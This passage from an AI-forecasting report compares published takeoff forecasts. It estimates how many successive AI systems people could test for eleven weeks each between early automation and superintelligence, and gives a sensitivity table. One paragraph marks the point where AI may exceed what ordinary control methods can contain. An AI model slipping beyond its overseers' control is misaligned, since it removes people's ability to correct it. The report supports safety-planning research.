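The distance comes from Forethought's estimate of ten years of progress from ASARA, which is roughly equivalent to the SC. Davidson and Houlden calculated the first six years, to a SIAR, from Greenblatt's rate of a 20-fold rise in rank per OOM, and assumed the other four. At their rate of one OOM a year, ten years of progress is ten OOMs. A fourfold increase is 0.6 OOMs, so ten OOMs equal about 17 fourfold increases.

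Greenblatt's other measure of skill, which uses standard deviations (SDs), puts superintelligence 9.2 OOMs beyond full automation. The two results are close but not independent, because both use his guesses about how much an OOM improves AI.

If the company really introduced 17 systems in 56 weeks, each would be in use for just over three weeks, so no eleven-week test would finish before the next system arrived. The company could test five systems thoroughly before replacing them if it kept each one for eleven weeks, but each new system would then have about 100 times the effective compute of the last. That gap would be far too large for anyone to assume that one system's results applied to the next (own arithmetic, assuming an even pace).

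### Working out the AI Futures Model column

Lifland gives a 30% chance of ASI within one year of the AC and a 60% chance within three. If the logarithm of takeoff length follows a bell curve, the median is about 2.1 years. Under the same assumption, the model's unadjusted probabilities for the same periods, 26% and 43%, give a median of about 4.5 years. Lifland's adjustments therefore roughly halve the median, though the 4.5 years is an extrapolation beyond the published figures.

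The distance to ASI depends on how good the AI is at the start, which Kokotajlo checked in the December 2025 version of the model. With his settings, AI has about the research taste of a company's median researcher once it makes coding roughly ten times as fast, which should be close to the AC milestone. On Greenblatt's figures, this researcher is about 1.5 SDs above the median of a field of 2 million people, and ASI is about 15 SDs above that median. The AI therefore has to gain about 13.5 SDs, which takes 11.3 OOMs at 1.2 SDs per OOM.

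If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, it covers only 1.3 OOMs of this distance in two years, so better software has to supply the other ten. Extra compute would also help with experiments, but this calculation leaves out that effect.

The distance allows about 19 systems, and two years is enough for nine tests. The number of tests could be far from this median of nine. Lifland gives a 30% chance that the takeoff takes less than a year, which leaves time for at most four tests, and a 40% chance that it takes more than three years, which leaves time for at least fourteen. All the figures in this column are this report's calculations.

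### The sceptical case

The limit of about one order of magnitude that Forethought attributes to Erdil and Barnett applies to software alone. It isn't a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, so its column requires more assumptions than the others.

This estimate assumes that full automation doubles the pace of software progress, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. The first OOM takes about ten months. Software progress then stops accelerating, and AI covers the remaining 8.2 OOMs at the recent overall pace of one a year, so the whole process takes about nine years. It would take longer if growth in compute slows, as Greenblatt expects around 2029.

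At that pace, each of the fifteen systems would be in use for about seven months on average. Learning from one system before building the next would work best in this scenario. Sceptics of a software explosion and believers in one expect AI to advance by a similar amount, and they mostly disagree about how much time people will have for each step.

### Comparing the pace

Dividing each forecast's distance by its time gives an average pace. This is about 9 OOMs a year for *AI 2027*, 6 for Greenblatt, between 5 and 6 for Lifland, 3.6 for Forethought and about 1 for the sceptical case. Lifland's figure covers the whole takeoff, including the early part when people still do much of the research, while Greenblatt's covers only the first year after full automation, so the two aren't directly comparable.

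The differences are clearer when the forecasts are measured to the same end point, a SIAR. In *AI 2027*, the median date for a SIAR is eight months after the SC. Davidson and Houlden put it about six years of progress beyond ASARA, and with every input at its median, their model takes a little over two years to get that far. Without more compute, the model would not cover the four further years of progress to superintelligence in any realistic time, because *r* falls towards zero as software nears its limits (own arithmetic from their formula).

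Greenblatt's forecast is between these two. He starts from AI roughly as good as the best researchers, which is about five OOMs short of a SIAR. At a steady six OOMs a year, reaching a SIAR would take ten months. By *AI 2027*'s median dates, it takes four months from a similar starting point, from July to November 2027. The gap between *AI 2027* and Forethought is much larger in these comparisons than in the count of tests, because they measure the time needed to reach a particular level of ability.

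### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the *AI 2027* column and makes one change in each row. The rows that change the start or end point use distances from Forethought's estimates, which put the best human researcher about 1.5 OOMs beyond ASARA. All the results are this report's own calculations.

| Change | Systems the distance allows | Tests the time allows | Most systems people could test |
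|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| Start at SAR instead of SC | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| End at SIAR instead of ASI | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| End when AI is 4 SDs above the best human | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 SD per OOM instead of 1.2 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.3 SDs per OOM | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Four-week tests | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Sixteen-week tests | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Takeoff takes 3 months | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Takeoff takes until 2100 | 17 | Over 300 | 17 |

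The last two rows use the ends of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval, and they change the count more than any other row. Uncertainty about how long takeoff will last therefore affects the count more than the choice of milestones does. In the slowest case, time no longer limits the count, because people can test a system after every fourfold step.

Cutting a test from eleven weeks to four nearly triples the number of systems people could test. Cutting it below about three weeks doesn't increase that number, because there would already be time to test all 17 systems. Developers and evaluators can work on testing time in advance, unlike the length of takeoff.

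Moving either the start or end point removes two or three tests, and moving both removes four. The median dates put only four months between SAR (full automation) and SIAR (AI far better than any human researcher), enough for one eleven-week test. The same forecast leaves time to test five systems between the SC and ASI.

The fourth row stops at roughly the level beyond which Greenblatt thinks fairly ordinary methods would no longer control an AI. If progress is even up to the SIAR milestone, AI reaches this level after about six and a half months. Only two of the five tests that fit into the whole takeoff would be finished by then. This count is more useful than the total for people who want to learn from systems they can still contain.

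The number of SDs per OOM does not affect the count in this table, even at 3.3, because *AI 2027* forecasts the calendar time directly. A different rate changes the distance in OOMs, but this would change the count only if the distance allowed fewer than five systems.

The rate matters much more for a forecast that gives an amount of progress per year. If Greenblatt's six OOMs a year continued at an even pace, AI would reach ASI in about eighteen months at 1.2 SDs per OOM, which is enough time for seven tests. At 3.3 SDs per OOM, it would take less than seven months, enough for two tests. Adopting the higher rate therefore makes the takeoff in Greenblatt's forecast much shorter, but gives no reason to shorten the one in *AI 2027*.
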